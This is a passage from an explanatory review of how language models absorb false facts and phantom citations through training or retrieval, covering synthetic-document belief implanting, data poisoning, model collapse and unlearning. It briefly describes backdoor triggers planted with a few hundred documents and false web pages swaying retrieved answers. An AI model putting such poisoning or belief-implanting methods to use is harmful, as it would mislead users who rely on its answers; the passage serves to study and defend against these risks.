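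In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chatbot model, on one falsehood at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, not 350 °F. An AI model wrote news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the claim as true, and the team trained on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 of them. The model usually began to answer in line with the falsehood between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1–5 million tokens. Plausible claims needed fewer documents than absurd ones.

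Another result is easy to mistake for a test of dose. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, report a score that rises from 0.08 to 0.28 when Qwen3-8B trains on 100 documents for each false fact. But they measured this score on 80 other false facts, which the model had never trained on and which they placed in its prompt. The score is the share of answers that treated the fact as true without mentioning that it came from the prompt. The untrained model scored 0.08, and the score was already 0.21 with one document per fact. (The paper's text gives 0.08 as the one-document score, but its table shows that this belongs to the untrained model.)

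The experiment is more relevant to retrieval, which also adds outside text to a model's prompt. Even without special training, Qwen3-8B agreed with the false fact in 30% of its answers, although it usually cited the prompt as the source. A false web page can therefore affect an answer without entering training data.

### Why concentrated training exaggerates the danger

In Slocum and colleagues' main setup, half of the training documents supported one false claim and the other half were ordinary web pages. In a corpus like FineWeb, a million tokens about one claim would make up only one in every 15 million tokens. Their training also came last, so no later text could weaken what the model had learned. In pretraining, a model trains on a given page once or a few times, among trillions of tokens on other subjects and before all later stages of training.

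In the experiments, models trained on the false documents without ordinary web pages sometimes brought up the false claim in answers to barely related questions. A model trained on an invented success story about the drug Relyvrio mentioned it when a user asked for advice on a career in health policy. Adding the web pages and marking the false documents with a special tag made this much less common.

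Research on backdoors raises the opposite worry. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its prompt contains a trigger, such as an unusual string of characters. Graf and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Souly and others that 250 documents can be enough to create one, whatever the size of the model or the corpus. If the same were true of false facts, any phantom reference cited in a few hundred papers could end up in every large model.

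A backdoor trigger is easier to learn than a false fact because it hardly appears anywhere else in the corpus, so no other text teaches the model a different response. Researchers also test the backdoor by putting the exact trigger in the prompt. A false fact has to affect answers to ordinary questions, for which the corpus offers many other answers. For a phantom reference, the closest equivalent to a trigger test would be a user typing most of the title and the model filling in the authors and journal. That would matter less than a model citing the phantom reference to someone who had only asked for sources on insomnia.

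### Correct answers with wrong decisions

Most of these experiments test a model with direct questions about the false fact, which may miss some of the damage. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 for each country. They trained control models on the same number of true statements. In a game with a board of eight cities, a program then asked each model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was among four named cities. A fixed rule picked the city that best fitted the answers.

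When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital 96–100% of the time. But in the game, their answers led to the false capital on only 3–21% of boards, 2–14 percentage points more than for the control models. Their accuracy also fell by 3–26 points. In many of the extra mistakes, the answers led to a third city, because a mix of true and false answers can point to neither the true capital nor the false one.

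Some game decisions also changed where the models' direct answers stayed correct. With 500 false statements per country, two small models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. But these cases accounted for 26 of the 63 game decisions that switched from the true capital to the false one in the smaller model, and 12 of 18 in the larger. The training had weakened the models' preference for the true capital without reversing it, so a check of direct answers alone would have missed the effect.

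Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. The police had actually taken legal action against 183 people for various offenses and charged 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. After a Qwen3.5 model trained on 100 passages based on the posts, 15 of its 36 answers about the fires said there had been arrests for arson. Only three did after training on corrected posts, and only one after training on neutral text. Seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed more than half of the false answers.

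Something similar could happen with phantom references. If a corpus omits reference lists, a model could learn an unsupported claim without training on the phantom reference cited for it. But the bushfire passages made up nearly 2% of the training text in that experiment, and a claim from one paper would make up a far smaller share.

### Whether a model would learn a phantom reference

A model is very unlikely to remember a phantom reference that appears only once or a few times. Lu and Zhang's small model needed more appearances than that, and GPT-4.1 started to recall real papers well only at 90 citations. Most phantoms seem to be this rare. In the *GhostCite* data, only nine of more than 700 invalid titles appeared in three or more papers.

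This supports Tay, who doubts that models learn phantom references in training, because each one makes up so little of the training data. But a few phantoms are much more common. The education paper that Tay investigated has 43 citations, the wrong title for *AugMix* has 220, and Elsevier's invented article by Van der Geer has more than 500. Judging by citation counts, which are a rough measure, a model could well have learned the last two.

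Phantom references are also easier to learn than most falsehoods in one respect, because they already look like what a model would write. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to a false claim before training predicted fairly well whether the training would work. This resemblance also makes it hard to prove that a model has learned a phantom reference, since it might produce the same one without having seen it.

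Zhao and colleagues warn of harm to future research as "human and AI systems draw on the existing literature". If drawing on the literature includes retrieval, this is already happening, as Tay's test with the education paper showed. The evidence that fabrications return through training is much weaker, because Zhao and colleagues did not test any later models.

Their warning is more convincing for phantoms as a group. Besides naming prominent authors more often, phantoms tend to list fewer authors than real references do and are less likely to put the most senior researcher last. A model could learn these patterns from many different phantoms without memorizing any of them. Since phantoms are still well under 1% of references in most collections, any such effect is probably small for now.

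No published study seems to have tested directly whether models learn phantom references. Van der Geer's article would be a good first test. Researchers could give a model without web search the beginning of the reference and measure how much probability it assigns to the rest, then do the same with made-up references in the same style that have never appeared anywhere. If the model assigned much more probability to the Van der Geer reference, it had almost certainly seen that reference in training. Researchers would then have to ask the model ordinary questions about scientific writing to see whether it ever cites the article.

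### What happens when models train on each other's output

Model collapse can happen even if no model learns a false statement, because each model is trained on only a sample of what the previous one could produce, and small sampling errors add up. A simple example replaces the language model with a bell curve, or Gaussian, that has a mean μ and a variance σ², which measures how widely the values spread. Suppose someone draws n values from this curve, fits a new bell curve to them, draws n values from the new curve, and so on.

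The new mean is the sample average x̄, and the new variance is the average squared distance from x̄. The values always lie a little closer to their own average than to the true mean:

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)²

On average, the first term on the right is nσ². The second is σ², because an average of n values has a variance of σ²/n. Dividing the difference by n gives

expected new variance = (nσ² − σ²)/n = (1 − 1/n)σ²

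After T rounds, the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵀσ². With 100 values per round, it halves in 69 rounds. The mean also drifts, and nothing returns it to its original value. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would keep the expected variance constant, but the variance would still shrink in most runs, offset by growth in a few.

Rare items disappear first. An item with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples, and a model trained only on those samples can't recover it. Satharasi and Iyengar (2025), in *Future of AI Models*, describe the same tendency in language models, whose output contains too much common material and too little rare material. If a model loses rarely cited papers this way, it may invent more references on the subjects they covered, though no one seems to have measured this.

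### Keeping the old data

The calculation assumes that each model's output replaces all earlier data. The result changes if the developer keeps everything and adds the new samples to it. By round k, the new samples are only 1/k of the total, so their contribution to the variance of the mean falls by a factor of k². An upper limit on the mean's expected squared error is then

replacing: (σ²/n) · (1 + 1 + 1 + …)

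accumulating: (σ²/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) < (π²/6) · σ²/n

The sum in the second line never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds there are. The error therefore stays below about 1.64 times what it was after the first fit, which used only real data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) cites Dey and Donoho's 2024 paper, *Universality of the π²/6 pathway in avoiding model collapse*.

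A developer can also replace the old data but include some fresh real data in each round. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% makes a qualitative difference. The Gaussian example is consistent with this. This table shows how much of the original variance remains on average when each round adds or uses 100 values.

| Rounds | Everything replaced | 99 model values and 1 fresh real value | New values added to all the old ones |
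|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 98% |
| 100 | 37% | 68% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 66% | 98% |

With larger samples, 1% of real data does even better. At 1,000 values per round, the variance levels off at about 95%.

Machine-written text can harm a model even if the model doesn't collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof of "strong" model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This is compatible with the accumulation result, because errors that stay within a limit can still keep a model from getting as good as it would have on real data alone.

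The accumulation result also covers only random errors, which partly cancel out. Suppose every model's output is shifted in the same direction by b, much as Claude favors the name Elena Vasquez in invented biographies. After 100 rounds of replacement, the mean has moved by 100b. With accumulation, it has moved by only about 4.2b but is still drifting slowly. If people add as much new text as models do in every round, the drift levels off at b. Continued human writing therefore protects better against repeated falsehoods than an archive of old text alone.

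The web is closer to accumulation than to replacement. Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots, people continue to write new pages, and developers choose what to include. Satharasi and Iyengar looked for early signs of collapse in English Wikipedia articles from 2013 to 2025 and found that the articles had become steadily more similar to each other. But the rise began long before chatbots, so something else must have caused at least part of it. They did not test whether models trained on the articles had become worse.

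### Removing what a model has learned

The surest way to remove a falsehood from a model is to delete it from the corpus and retrain from scratch. Nobody would do this for a single phantom reference, but a developer can clean the corpus before training the next model. The developer has to know what to delete, and simple rules can remove too much. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would also delete articles that explain the error. Retraining also can't stop a model from inventing new references. Kalai and colleagues showed that models make errors even when trained on a corpus that contains none.

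Further training on other text does not reliably make a model forget falsehoods it has learned. Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals for countries and trained them further on text that never mentioned those countries. The number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training on the true facts worked much better by one measure. Models whose original training had replaced true statements with false ones preferred the true capital in 96–100% of direct comparisons after correction. Yet their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Control models that had never trained on the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same correction.

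The result was less alarming for models that had seen the false statements beside the true ones, as usually happens on the web. After correction, these models preferred the true capital 98.8% of the time and scored 82.7% in the game. These detailed tests used only one small model, and in two other model families the correction also harmed models that had never seen the falsehoods. But the tests show that a model can answer every direct question about a fact correctly and still make bad decisions that depend on it.

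This matters for unlearning, methods that try to remove specific knowledge from a model without full retraining. A developer could conclude that a falsehood is gone because the model no longer states it, while the model's other answers remain distorted. There seem to be no published tests of unlearning on phantom references. Even removing a phantom reference completely might achieve little, because the model can make up others.

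Model editing changes selected parameters to replace one association with another, such as "Paris" with "Rome" as the capital of France. Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit, a leading method, to insert their 24 falsehoods. It often changed one aspect of a claim but failed to make the model's other answers consistent with it, and adding more edits did not reliably help. A correction that involves several connected facts would face the same difficulty. Phantom references are also awkward to edit, because there may be no true reference to put in their place.

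Churina and colleagues temporarily replaced part of a misled model's internal state with the corresponding state from a clean version. This reversed up to 56.8% of its false preferences. The method helps locate where in the model the errors arise, but it isn't a practical repair, because anyone who has the clean version could use that instead.

The remaining option is to correct the answer without changing the model. Asking the model to reconsider may not be enough. In tests by Slocum and colleagues, models usually stuck to their falsehoods when another AI argued against them over four turns, and telling a model to think for longer made almost no difference.

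An outside check is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model's memory. The address checker that Rao and colleagues tested and the citation codes that Tay describes work the same way whether the model learned a phantom source in training or made it up. But neither can correct a false claim that the model attributes to a real source or states without a source.
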